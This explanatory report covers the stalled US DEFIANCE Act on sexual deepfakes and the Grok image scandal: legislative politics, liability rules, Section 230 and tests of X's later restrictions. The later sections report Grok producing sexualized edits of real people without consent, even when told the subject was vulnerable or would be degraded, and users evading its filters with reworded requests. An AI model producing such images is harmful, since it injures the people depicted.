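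One difference between the chambers is how a bill reaches a vote. In the Senate, any member can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill, and the request takes a few minutes. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They can let a popular bill wait without opposing it, and a member of the minority such as Ocasio-Cortez can't force a vote unless a majority of the House signs a petition for one.

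The House has two versions of the bill. Ocasio-Cortez's H.R. 3562 went to the Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio, on the day she introduced it, and was still there in July 2026, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026). The House is holding the Senate's S. 1837 "at the desk", which means it has received the bill but not sent it to a committee. House leaders could bring S. 1837 directly to the floor, and if the House passed it unchanged, it would go to the president. Passing H.R. 3562 would take longer because the Senate would then have to approve it too, even though the two texts are substantively the same.

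Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, sounded encouraging at first, telling Garcia in January, "I'm certainly in favor of it," but adding that "we've got to find the vote tally". The Sexual Violence Prevention Association took his support as a sign of momentum. It also cited a White House roundtable, where survivors discussed the bill, as evidence that the administration supported it, though the meeting alone is weak evidence of support.

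On 22 January Ocasio-Cortez and Lee held a news conference at the Capitol with Paris Hilton, the television personality and activist. Hilton said that someone had released a private, intimate video of her when she was 19, and that more than 100,000 explicit AI-generated images of her now existed. Francesca Mani, a 17-year-old from New Jersey, said she was 14 when she became a victim of deepfakes, and that her school told her nobody could be held accountable because there was no law. Lee said she was "very optimistic" that the Judiciary Committee would soon consider the bill. Ocasio-Cortez described "positive and encouraging conversations" with Johnson.

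Some of the Republicans who supported the bill were not critics of X. Anna Paulina Luna, who had called for sanctions on Britain if it banned the site, cosponsored the bill and attended the news conference. Nancy Mace of South Carolina also attended. She told Garcia that she had just had a sexually explicit Grok image taken down, but blamed "the human who's prompting the technology". A bill that lets victims sue the people responsible for an image is consistent with that view. Their support makes it harder to argue that loyalty to Musk held the bill up. Garcia noted that Musk had promised on New Year's Day to give money to Republican candidates, but gave no evidence that he had lobbied against the bill. When the Washington Examiner asked Ocasio-Cortez about pushback from technology companies, she said the bill's supporters were "OK on that front".

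In June 2026, OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee announced. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Backs US Defiance Act Against Nonconsensual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the date as 24 June. OpenAI competes with xAI and has its own image generator, so it presumably did not expect the bill to expose it to many lawsuits. The House did not vote after the endorsement either.

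### The reports of July 2026

By the summer, supporters had begun to blame particular people for the lack of a House vote. After Graham died in July, Ocasio-Cortez told a reporter that he and Hawley had been "instrumental" in winning bipartisan support for the bill. She said of the House, "we just gotta ask Jim Jordan".

On 23 July Politico's Playbook newsletter reported that Republican leaders were "scuttling" the bill because they did not want to hand Ocasio-Cortez a major legislative victory, according to four people who worked closely on it. One of them said that everything was in place for the bill to pass, "except that they don't want her to have this". Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) summarizes the report in detail. Ocasio-Cortez had told Playbook that week that she was not ruling out a run for president in 2028. A poll of New Hampshire Democrats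 had just put her first among possible candidates, with 22 percent, according to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*.

Jordan did not confirm this. He told Politico that the DEFIANCE Act was a "very important piece of legislation" and that "we're talking to Laurel about it", meaning Lee, but he acknowledged that the committee had no action planned. Two days before the report, Johnson said he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee. He did not mention that the Senate's copy did not need to go through the committee.

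The four anonymous sources had worked on the bill, so they had an interest in pressuring the leaders, and they may have been guessing at the motives of people on the other side of a negotiation. Lee is a better witness because, as a Republican, she had a reason to protect her party's leaders. She told Politico that she had "growing concern" about the delay. She did not quite say that Ocasio-Cortez's role was a barrier, but said, apparently about that role, "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier".

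The House's treatment of the Take It Down Act makes the political explanation more plausible. The House passed that bill in April 2025, even though it put new duties on platforms and free speech advocates were unhappy with it, which might have made it harder to pass than the DEFIANCE Act. Its lead House sponsor was a Republican, María Elvira Salazar, and Melania Trump supported it. Johnson and other House leaders joined the first lady at an event for the bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act* announced their promise. The DEFIANCE Act had nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties by July 2026, but its lead House sponsor was not a Republican, and the first lady is not publicly known to have actively helped it. Comparing two bills can't show whether the sponsor's party or the first lady's help mattered more.

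The House may have other reasons for not voting. It also failed to act on the 2024 version, which Ocasio-Cortez already sponsored, when a presidential campaign by her was a more distant prospect. Lee's remark in January that "extensive work" had dealt with any First Amendment problems suggests that somebody had raised them. But neither Johnson nor Jordan has publicly named a flaw in the bill, and both have praised it. Ocasio-Cortez said in a broadcast interview on 30 July that the bill was frozen because her name was on it (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*).

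### The last weeks of the Congress

Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November 2026, where she and Ocasio-Cortez again called on the House to pass the bill, Williams (2026) reported in *Capitol Lens*. Hilton said she had stood at the Capitol ten months earlier, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), and she told reporters that "the laws aren't protecting us". The next day, according to Semblen, CNBC quoted OpenAI as saying that the bill was smart legislation and that the House should pass it.

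In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal asking supporters to phone Congress, the digital rights group Fight for the Future called the weeks before the House's December break the last chance to pass the bill. The group put the responsibility on Johnson, who could schedule a vote on the Senate-passed bill at any time. On 2 December the bill was still at the desk, and the House had not voted on it.

The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law lapses with it. If the House has not passed S. 1837 by then, the sponsors will have to introduce the DEFIANCE Act again, without Graham, and the Senate will have to pass it a third time.

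## Which Grok images the DEFIANCE Act would cover, and who could be sued

Most of the sexualized images that Grok posted in January 2026 would fall outside the DEFIANCE Act even if the House passed it. The bill covers nudity, sexual fluids and sexual conduct, while Grok mostly put people into bikinis and underwear. The bill would probably not help people whom Grok had already shown nude. It has no clause applying it to past conduct, and US courts normally presume that a new civil liability doesn't cover acts from before it became law. Someone who reposted an old picture after the bill took effect could still be liable for the new disclosure.

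### The definition of an intimate digital forgery

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, as the Senate passed it, would amend section 6851, the right to sue enacted in 2022. An image must meet every part of the bill's definition to count as an intimate digital forgery.

To be covered, an image must be an "intimate visual depiction", a term the bill takes almost unchanged from existing law. The U.S. Code currently lists sexually explicit conduct under sexual fluids, apparently because of a drafting error, and the bill moves it to its own line.

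The picture must also show an identifiable person. A face or a birthmark can identify someone, and so can information displayed with the picture. Cropping out a woman's face therefore might not help a defendant if the woman's username appeared in the same thread.

The bill would cover a picture only if software or some other technical means created it and it falsely represents either the person or whatever makes the picture intimate. Because the definition requires something false, a court would probably reject the argument that an invented torso is not the plaintiff's body, even though the bill keeps the phrase "whose body appears in whole or in part". The bill's findings also give the example of a face pasted onto the body of a "real or fictitious" person.

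Finally, a reasonable person viewing the picture as a whole must be unable to distinguish it from an authentic one. A cartoon or a crude collage fails this test. A badly drawn hand in the corner probably wouldn't matter, though "indistinguishable" is a strict standard and defendants would point to every visible flaw.

A label or context showing that an image is fake does not exempt it from the Act. This rule matters a great deal for Grok because probably few people thought that pictures posted by a chatbot's account were real. Without the rule, a defendant could argue that no reasonable person would have taken them for authentic.

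### Five kinds of image

As under existing law, a picture of a woman in an opaque bikini falls outside the definition. A plaintiff might still argue that the picture shows sexually explicit conduct. The child-exploitation statute that defines that term includes "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and in *United States v. Knox* (1994) a federal appeals court held that such exhibition does not require nudity. But *Knox* concerned videos that focused closely on clothed girls, and the argument would be hard to sustain for a picture of an adult standing on a beach.

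Transparent clothing is harder to classify because the bill does not change the word "uncovered". A defendant would argue that thin cloth is still a covering and that Congress could have written "visible". The plaintiff would answer that a fully transparent garment leaves the body uncovered, and could cite the findings, which describe a photograph altered so that the person "appears to be nude". The plaintiff seems to have the better argument if the material is completely clear, and the defendant if it only hints at what is underneath.

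If Grok adds sexual fluids to a photograph, the bill can cover the picture even when the person is fully clothed, because its definition includes fluids on any part of the body. A euphemistic request wouldn't take the picture outside the bill, since the definition depends on what the picture shows, but the euphemism might make it harder to prove what the user knew.

Full nudity is the clearest case, though it came mostly from Grok's website and app rather than its public account.

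The bill covers realistic nude images of people of any age, but one of its tests applies only after puberty, so it can cover less of a young child's body than of an adult's. A picture of a child in swimwear would be covered only if it amounted to lascivious exhibition, and *Knox* is a much closer precedent here. Some victims can already sue separately under a child-exploitation law, section 2255 of title 18, but the bill would not let them recover twice from the same person for the same conduct and image.

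In January, Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass* described the pictures users were requesting as "most commonly women dressed in bikinis or clear tape". This was a reporter's impression, but published counts also suggest that swimwear and underwear were far more common than nudity. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against xAI alleges that Grok turned a fully clothed photograph of her into a revealing bikini picture. She worried that her employer or coworkers would see it. The DEFIANCE Act would give her no claim against anyone unless the bikini exposed one of the body parts the law lists.

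### What a defendant must have done and known

Even when a picture meets the definition, the plaintiff must show that the defendant did one of the things in this table with the state of mind listed beside it.

| What the defendant did | State of mind the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Produced or possessed the forgery | Acted knowingly and intended to disclose it; knew or recklessly disregarded that the person shown had not consented |
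| Disclosed it | Acted knowingly; knew or recklessly disregarded the lack of consent |
| Solicited and received it | Acted knowingly; knew or recklessly disregarded the lack of consent |
| Produced it, with or without any plan to disclose it | Acted knowingly; knew or recklessly disregarded both the lack of consent and the fact or reasonable likelihood of harm to the person shown |

A person recklessly disregards a lack of consent if they see a serious risk that the other person hasn't agreed and go ahead anyway. Consent has to be affirmative and voluntary, so a user could not claim that a woman consented by posting the original photograph publicly. The conduct must also involve interstate or foreign commerce, which using the internet nearly always does.

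The 2022 law covers only disclosure, so liability for production alone would be a large change. One plaintiff suing xAI alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. The pictures did not appear on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. If pictures like these met the definition, a victim could sue the person who made them without proving any plan to share them. A person who only looks at a forgery, or keeps a copy without intending to disclose it, would not be liable.

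The exceptions in the 2022 law would still apply. They cover police, courts and matters of public concern, as well as good-faith disclosures for medical purposes or to report unlawful content, and disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown.

### Damages, court orders and time limits

A winning plaintiff could choose liquidated damages of $150,000. The amount would rise to $250,000 if the defendant's conduct was connected to actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the plaintiff, or directly caused someone else to commit or attempt any of these.

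The plaintiff could instead recover actual damages plus any profit the defendant made from the conduct. To establish the profit, the plaintiff has to prove only the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant must then show which expenses to deduct and how much of the money came from other sources. This option would be most useful against someone who sells forgeries or runs a nudification tool. The court could add punitive damages and legal costs to either award.

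The bill would let a court order a defendant to delete or destroy an image as well as stop displaying it. It would also expand privacy protections by letting a court seal documents that identify the plaintiff and keep the images in its custody. Courts already have some power to protect plaintiffs' privacy. In July 2026 a federal judge let the women suing xAI keep their pseudonyms because they reasonably feared harm and retaliation, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported.

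A plaintiff would have ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. The period would start even if she does not know who was responsible.

### The user who asked and the account that reposted

The bill most clearly covers the user who asks Grok for an image. It might be debatable whether prompting Grok counts as having "produced" an image, but a user who tags Grok and gets a nude in reply has solicited and received it. Liability also depends on what Grok makes. If the user asks for a nude and Grok returns an image of the person in an opaque bikini, there is no forgery, whatever the user intended. If the user asks for a bikini and Grok unexpectedly returns a nude, the user can deny having knowingly solicited one.

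A user who reposts the picture has probably disclosed it, because the law defines disclosure as transferring, publishing, distributing or making something accessible. Someone who reposts it as a joke while the woman pictured is visibly objecting would find it hard to deny knowing that she hadn't consented. Someone who shares it to report the abuse or warn her could rely on the law's exceptions.

But Section 230 may protect the reposter. It bars courts from treating the provider or a *user* of an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. The bill doesn't change this, so people who spread an existing picture may be harder to hold liable for disclosure than the bill's wording suggests.

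### Whether xAI "knowingly" produced the images

Laurel Lee said the bill gave no claim against technology companies, but the American Inns of Court column *Unmoderated and Unhinged* interprets it as also imposing liability on "platforms that host" the images. The bill's text doesn't mention platforms. It allows suits against "any person", a term that normally includes companies in federal statutes.

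xAI's model drew the pictures, and xAI's account published them, so the company "produced" and "disclosed" them in the ordinary sense of those words. It is much less clear that it did so knowingly.

On a narrow reading of the bill's knowledge requirement, someone at xAI has to know about the particular picture, so the company would escape liability for most of what Grok posted, at least at first. On a broader reading, xAI only has to know what its product regularly did, and reporters had described Grok's undressing replies in May 2025. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI "knowingly" lets Grok create nonconsensual sexual images and trains Grok on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. But the bill's wording favours the narrow reading, because it refers to knowingly producing "the" forgery and to what the defendant knew about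 "the" person shown.

Courts sometimes treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew that fact. A plaintiff would need evidence that the company decided not to look, such as a message rejecting a filter because of what it would find. Poor safeguards alone would probably not be enough.

A plaintiff has a stronger case once she has reported the picture to the company. According to KQED, the three X users in the class action each reported their altered pictures to X. A company that reads such a report and leaves the forgery online knows about the particular picture, knows that the woman objects, and is still making the picture accessible. That could make xAI liable for disclosure after the report, though not for the hours or days before it.

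xAI told a Texas court in July that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports of suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the filing. The company offered these figures as evidence that it takes abuse seriously. Plaintiffs could also use them to argue that it knew how often users made such images, at least of children.

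### Section 230 and pictures that a company's own model makes

Even if a plaintiff proved that xAI acted knowingly, the company could still invoke Section 230. The DEFIANCE Act would not amend that law and includes a clause preserving other federal law.

Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) applies these rules to Grok's answers about whether war footage on X was genuine. It concludes that the protection is strongest when X hosts something a user made elsewhere, and weaker when Grok generates the answer.

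Villanueva relied partly on a Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a website for finding housemates. The site lost its protection for questions that required users to give discriminatory answers, but kept it for an open text box where they could write whatever they liked. xAI could compare Grok to the text box, since Grok lets users ask for anything and does not tell them to request nudes.

The comparison with Roommates.com has a serious weakness, because the box on that site displayed the words users typed, while Grok takes a short instruction and draws a body that no user supplied. That body makes the picture unlawful. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* similarly argues that Section 230 should not protect a false written statement that did not exist in any form before a chatbot published it. According to Reason, Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230,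 also thinks it provides no defence for content that ChatGPT creates.

A more inventive defence is that the chatbot itself might count as the "other" provider, a speaker separate from its developer, because the developer can't predict every response. But nobody can collect damages from a model. Reason quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that immunity for an AI's libels would leave the victim without recourse "against anyone". The same would be true of forgeries unless the user was also liable.

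Courts have decided only a few related cases, most of them about Meta and advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a California federal court ruled in March 2026 that Section 230 did not cover Meta's use of generative AI to help write fraudulent investment advertisements. The same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Facebook's algorithms had promoted such advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a blog post by Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman, compares the two rulings and adds that the plaintiffs lost anyway. The distinction between generating content and promoting it would help people suing xAI, because their complaint is about what Grok made.

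*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. The judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow the decision, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. An earlier ruling from the same federal district, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, favoured X. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the court held that X did not lose the protection by using generative AI to moderate content. The two rulings are compatible because moderating someone else's post is quite different from creating a new picture.

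No court is publicly known to have ruled on Section 230 in the lawsuits over Grok's images. In March, Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified a suit by three Tennessee teenagers as a possible test of Section 230. In September, a federal judge refused to pause the women's class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that decision was procedural.

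The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California's federal courts, has made it harder for companies to end such cases early. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), it dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings that had denied the company Section 230 protection. If a trial judge in California rejects xAI's Section 230 defence, xAI will usually have to wait until the case is over to appeal. In the meantime, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might show what xAI knew.

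### A claim worked through

Suppose the bill is law and an anonymous user has Grok make a realistic nude from a woman's photograph. She has spent $4,000 on therapy and lost $6,000 in pay, and the user made no profit. Because her actual damages are only $10,000, she chooses liquidated damages, which are $250,000 if she can show that the picture was part of a campaign of harassment. Adding $40,000 in legal costs gives a judgment of $290,000. The $250,000 figure comes from the bill, and the other amounts are invented.

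A victim who wants to sue the user must first identify them. She can see which X account tagged Grok, but the account may not show a real name. Her lawyer would typically sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena requiring X to hand over the account's email address, telephone number and IP addresses. A second subpoena, to an internet provider, might then produce a name. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, judges often want some evidence that the claim is valid before they allow such subpoenas. The search can also fail if the user had a disposable email account or used a service that hides their location. The bill's findings acknowledge that victims may not be able to discover who made an image, but the bill gives them no new way to find out.

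xAI's alleged record with the police is not encouraging. According to a complaint described by Michigan Public (2026), the company failed to give investigators a suspect's internet address even after several requests. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing plaintiffs against xAI, says the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children found that the police could not act on 90 percent of the company's reports because they lacked user information. These are one side's claims, and Michigan Public notes that many other companies also send the center reports with too little information. xAI would have less freedom to refuse a court's subpoena.

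Suppose the woman spends $10,000 trying to identify the user and has a 50 percent chance of success. If she succeeds, she spends another $30,000 on the case and has a 70 percent chance of winning. The user can pay only $30,000.

- Her expected cost is $10,000 + 0.5 × $30,000 = $25,000.
- Her expected recovery is 0.5 × 0.7 × $30,000 = $10,500.
- If the user could pay the whole judgment, her expected recovery would be 0.5 × 0.7 × $290,000 = $101,500.

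She would expect to lose $14,500 by suing the user who can't pay, and to gain $76,500 if he could pay. She might still sue to have the picture deleted. But a lawyer who works for a share of the award would prefer a defendant with a known address and plenty of money, such as xAI. A thousand plaintiffs who each won $150,000 from the company would collect $150 million in total.

### Free-speech objections and the supporters' replies

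The Center for Democracy and Technology gave the fullest constitutional defence of the bill in a letter that Durbin later quoted in the Senate. CDT (2024) accepted that the First Amendment protects much nonconsensual intimate imagery, so the law must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than that purpose requires. It thought parts of the bill would probably pass this test because defendants must act knowingly and be at least reckless about consent. It cited *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that recklessness was enough in a case about threats. It also argued that these images silence the people shown in them, mostly women, so allowing the images harms free expression too.

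CDT's summary of the version of the bill then before the Senate covers people who disclose or solicit forgeries, or who make or possess them with intent to disclose. It does not mention liability for production alone, which is in the text the Senate passed in 2026 and is probably the part most open to challenge. A person could owe $150,000 for a picture he made at home and showed to nobody. The requirement of actual or likely harm narrows this considerably, since a picture that stays hidden may never harm anyone. If a court struck down liability for production alone, a severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force.

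Critics could also object to the rule on labels, because a fake clearly marked as fake deceives nobody and satirists have long put public figures into humiliating scenes. Supporters can answer that the injury comes from exposure rather than deception, and the bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm. The exception for matters of public concern would protect some satire, but a judge would have to decide whether a realistic nude of a senator qualified.

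The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has warned Congress more generally against creating a property right in "replicas" of people, which it fears would suppress satire and other lawful speech. It would prefer that Congress build on existing laws against sharing intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act is fairly close to what EFF recommends, because it amends an existing law, covers only intimate images, and does not change intellectual property law.

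Fight for the Future (2024) endorsed the bill and praised its sponsors for protecting both the First Amendment and Section 230. It contrasted the bill with SESTA/FOSTA, the 2018 law that reduced Section 230's protection in sex trafficking cases and that the group blames for censorship. In the same statement, the group predicted that the bill would make "abusive tech corporations think twice", but preserving Section 230 may make that less likely.

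### Liability for users or for product makers

The main reason to hold users liable is still that they choose the victim and usually know whether she agreed. If companies had to pay for every mistake, they might also block much harmless editing. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* applies similar reasoning to defamation, and would in some cases treat the user as the speaker and the AI company as an intermediary.

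xAI has taken this position in court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make CSAM, its first suit against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. It relies on a clause in its terms of service to argue that he should cover its costs from his victims' lawsuits. Even if a court agreed, few individuals could pay them.

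The case for holding xAI liable is that it could have stopped a kind of edit for everyone with one change to Grok, whereas victims would have to identify and sue users one at a time. The company also profits from people using Grok and can spread the cost of safeguards across all its customers. A document published by the Senate Commerce Committee accepts that Section 230 may protect a platform that hosts users' AI-made content, but argues that a company that designs, trains and deploys a model is not a passive host of that model's output.

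A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 makes companies liable, letting the state seek $500,000 for each "access, download, or use" of a nudification feature. xAI challenged the law, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* replied that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" that spread these images. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticized the law because it isn't limited to nonconsensual images and could penalize the company when people edit photographs of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but opposed the final one, saying that it failed to balance free speech with remedies for victims. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October that a federal appeals court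 had temporarily blocked the law.

The problems with Minnesota's law come largely from its breadth. A legislature could make companies liable only for realistic, nonconsensual images, and exempt companies whose reasonable safeguards a user had deliberately evaded. That exemption would have been a poor defence for xAI in January, when short, plain requests still worked. To cover the bikini pictures, such a law would also need a broader definition than the DEFIANCE Act's, which would make it harder to defend under the First Amendment.

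## What X changed and what later tests found

X began restricting Grok's images on 8 January. The company said it had known about the sexualized pictures since 28 December, though reporters had described the same kind of abuse in May 2025.

People can reach Grok in several ways, and the restrictions did not cover them all at once. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an investigation under Canada's privacy law, distinguishes Grok's account on X, which replies publicly, from two private routes: a chatbot inside X, and Grok's own website and app.

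### The subscriber limit of 8 and 9 January

xAI first stopped Grok's public account from making or editing images for anyone without a paid X subscription. The Canadian commissioner dates this to 8 January. Most news reports date it to 9 January, and a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, put it between the two days. Nonsubscribers who asked for a picture now received a message with a link to subscribe.

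The "Edit Image" button, the website and the app remained free. According to the commissioner, the button took users to Grok's website, where they could download the edited picture or post it on X. Nonsubscribers could therefore still make the same edits, but they now had to publish the picture themselves in a separate step. Previously, when they tagged Grok, its account published the picture for them.

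xAI told the commissioner that on 8 January it also began blocking requests to the public account that would produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. X's public announcement of such a block came six days later.

### The announcement of 14 January

On 14 January X said through its Safety account that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to paying subscribers too, and the post confirmed that only they could create or edit images through the account (TechSpot, 2026).

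X said it now blocks all users from generating certain images in places "where such content is illegal", the German broadcaster DW reported. X did not name the places.

The announcement covered only real people. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films. It is unclear how far the block extended beyond the public account. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it applied the same measures to the private chatbot and to Grok's website and app. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not extend to the website or app, and most of the tests support that report.

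Earlier on 14 January, Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero". The sexualized images of children that researchers had described on X do not clearly contradict him, because he referred only to "naked" images and these mostly showed bikinis or transparent clothing. The material from Grok's website and app is harder to reconcile with his statement. A week earlier, WIRED had published Bouchaud's finding that some of it showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. However, nobody had established those people's ages, and Musk claimed only that he did not know of any such images.

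### The subscription for Grok's website and app in March

Around 20 March, free users of Grok Imagine began seeing prompts to subscribe. Some wondered whether this was a fault or a way to raise revenue, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. An xAI employee confirmed that the tool was for paying users only "in the near term", reportedly because the number of users had grown (LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026)).

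xAI described the change differently to the Canadian commissioner, listing it among its measures against prohibited images. It also gave a more exact account of the scope. Free users could no longer make anything in the "Imagine" tab of the website and app, but they could still make a limited amount in the "Chat" tab. Both explanations may be true. If the main reason was demand, though, xAI could restore free access as soon as it had more computing capacity, whatever users were asking Grok to make.

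By June, xAI said it had also become better at detecting children and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing. X told the commissioner in March that its earlier measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner was not persuaded, because X did not say what number had halved and xAI gave no figures for the website and app.

### Tests by journalists in January and February

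On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested the new block was not yet working. The most extensive test had started the day before, when nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain began giving Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit.

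Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82 percent, between 14 and 16 January, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. A London reporter described a colleague as shy and self-conscious and received a picture of him in a bikini. The reporter then told Grok that the man had been abused as a child, and Grok made more extreme pictures.

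The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, after asking X and xAI for comment, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67 percent). With so few prompts, the lower rate could be due to chance. When Grok did not comply, it often gave no reason, showed a generic error or drew somebody else. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

Reuters also gave the same or very similar prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that a chatbot can refuse when a user says the subject hasn't consented. The results are weaker evidence about the short requests common on X, which didn't mention consent. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so most of the pictures they obtained would probably fall outside the DEFIANCE Act.

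Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualized images. Conger and colleagues reported that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. AI Forensics wrote that people could still use Grok to sexualize individuals on 20 January. Two days later, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing the app, the website and the public account. But the nonprofit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers much more than edited photographs.

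On 26 January CBS News tested the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified users on X with a photograph of one of its reporters, who had consented. Grok edited the photograph to show the reporter in a transparent bikini. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reported that Grok complied each time, whether the request came from a device in Britain or through a VPN that made the device appear to be in Belgium or the United States.

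In the CBS test, Grok generated an explanation that it treated the edit as fiction because it did not know who the person was. This explanation is poor evidence of xAI's rules. But if Grok did follow such a rule, it would protect celebrities better than private individuals, whom a model is much less likely to recognize.

CBS News may have used Grok's private chatbot on X rather than its public account. If so, the result did not strictly break the promise of 14 January, though the difference would matter little to a woman whose photograph someone had altered.

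Engadget's later *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new measures stopped some of the more obvious requests but that users could still get round them with creative wording. By then Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia had lifted their blocks on Grok after promises from the company.

These trials show what Grok could still do, but not how often people used it that way. Lefkowitz's 2026 audit covered 43 incidents in which users had Grok sexualize a particular person, enough to identify a pattern in users' wording but not to show how common the abuse was. Lefkowitz argued that moving image generation behind a subscription made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

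### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues measured how common sexualized images were on Grok's public account between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had refused a data request they made in late 2025 under a provision of European law for researchers. So they created ten accounts that opened Grok's page of replies at random times each day and recorded the latest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules.

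The researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, about 2.5 percent, because people mostly use the account for other things, such as checking facts. The images were no longer available in 1,436 of these conversations, which left 50,041 to analyse.

An AI model, Qwen3.5, then examined the text and pictures in each conversation. It flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have explicitly requested a sexualized image of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. In a validation sample of 200 conversations, the model caught about 98 percent of the cases that a majority of three researchers identified, but it also wrongly flagged many others. One researcher therefore checked all 2,643 by hand and confirmed 1,526, which is 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. The team used only one reviewer so that fewer people would have to see disturbing pictures.

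In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users wrote as though they were the person in the picture and so may have consented. Excluding these leaves 1,469 conversations, or 2.94 percent. Even if all 1,436 conversations with missing images had involved this kind of abuse, the rate would still have been just under 6 percent.

The table shows what users asked for. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most conversations fell into several categories.

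| Type of request | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| Make clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Change to a sexualized outfit | 54.1% |
| Remove clothing or increase nudity | 42.2% |
| Swap in a particular costume | 28.4% |
| Add effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| Change the pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| Change the fabric or its transparency | 14.7% |
| Enlarge parts of the body | 10.3% |
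| Alter the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Replace clothing with swimwear | 5.2% |
| Change the face or expression | 5.1% |

Swimwear is rare in this list, even though "put her in a bikini" was the typical request in early January and X's announcement had mentioned bikinis by name. The low figure is consistent with a filter that blocked those requests while users moved on to other kinds of edit, as Conger and colleagues had seen with leotards. It doesn't prove that the filter worked, because nobody sorted the January requests into the same categories and the fashion for bikini pictures may have faded by itself.

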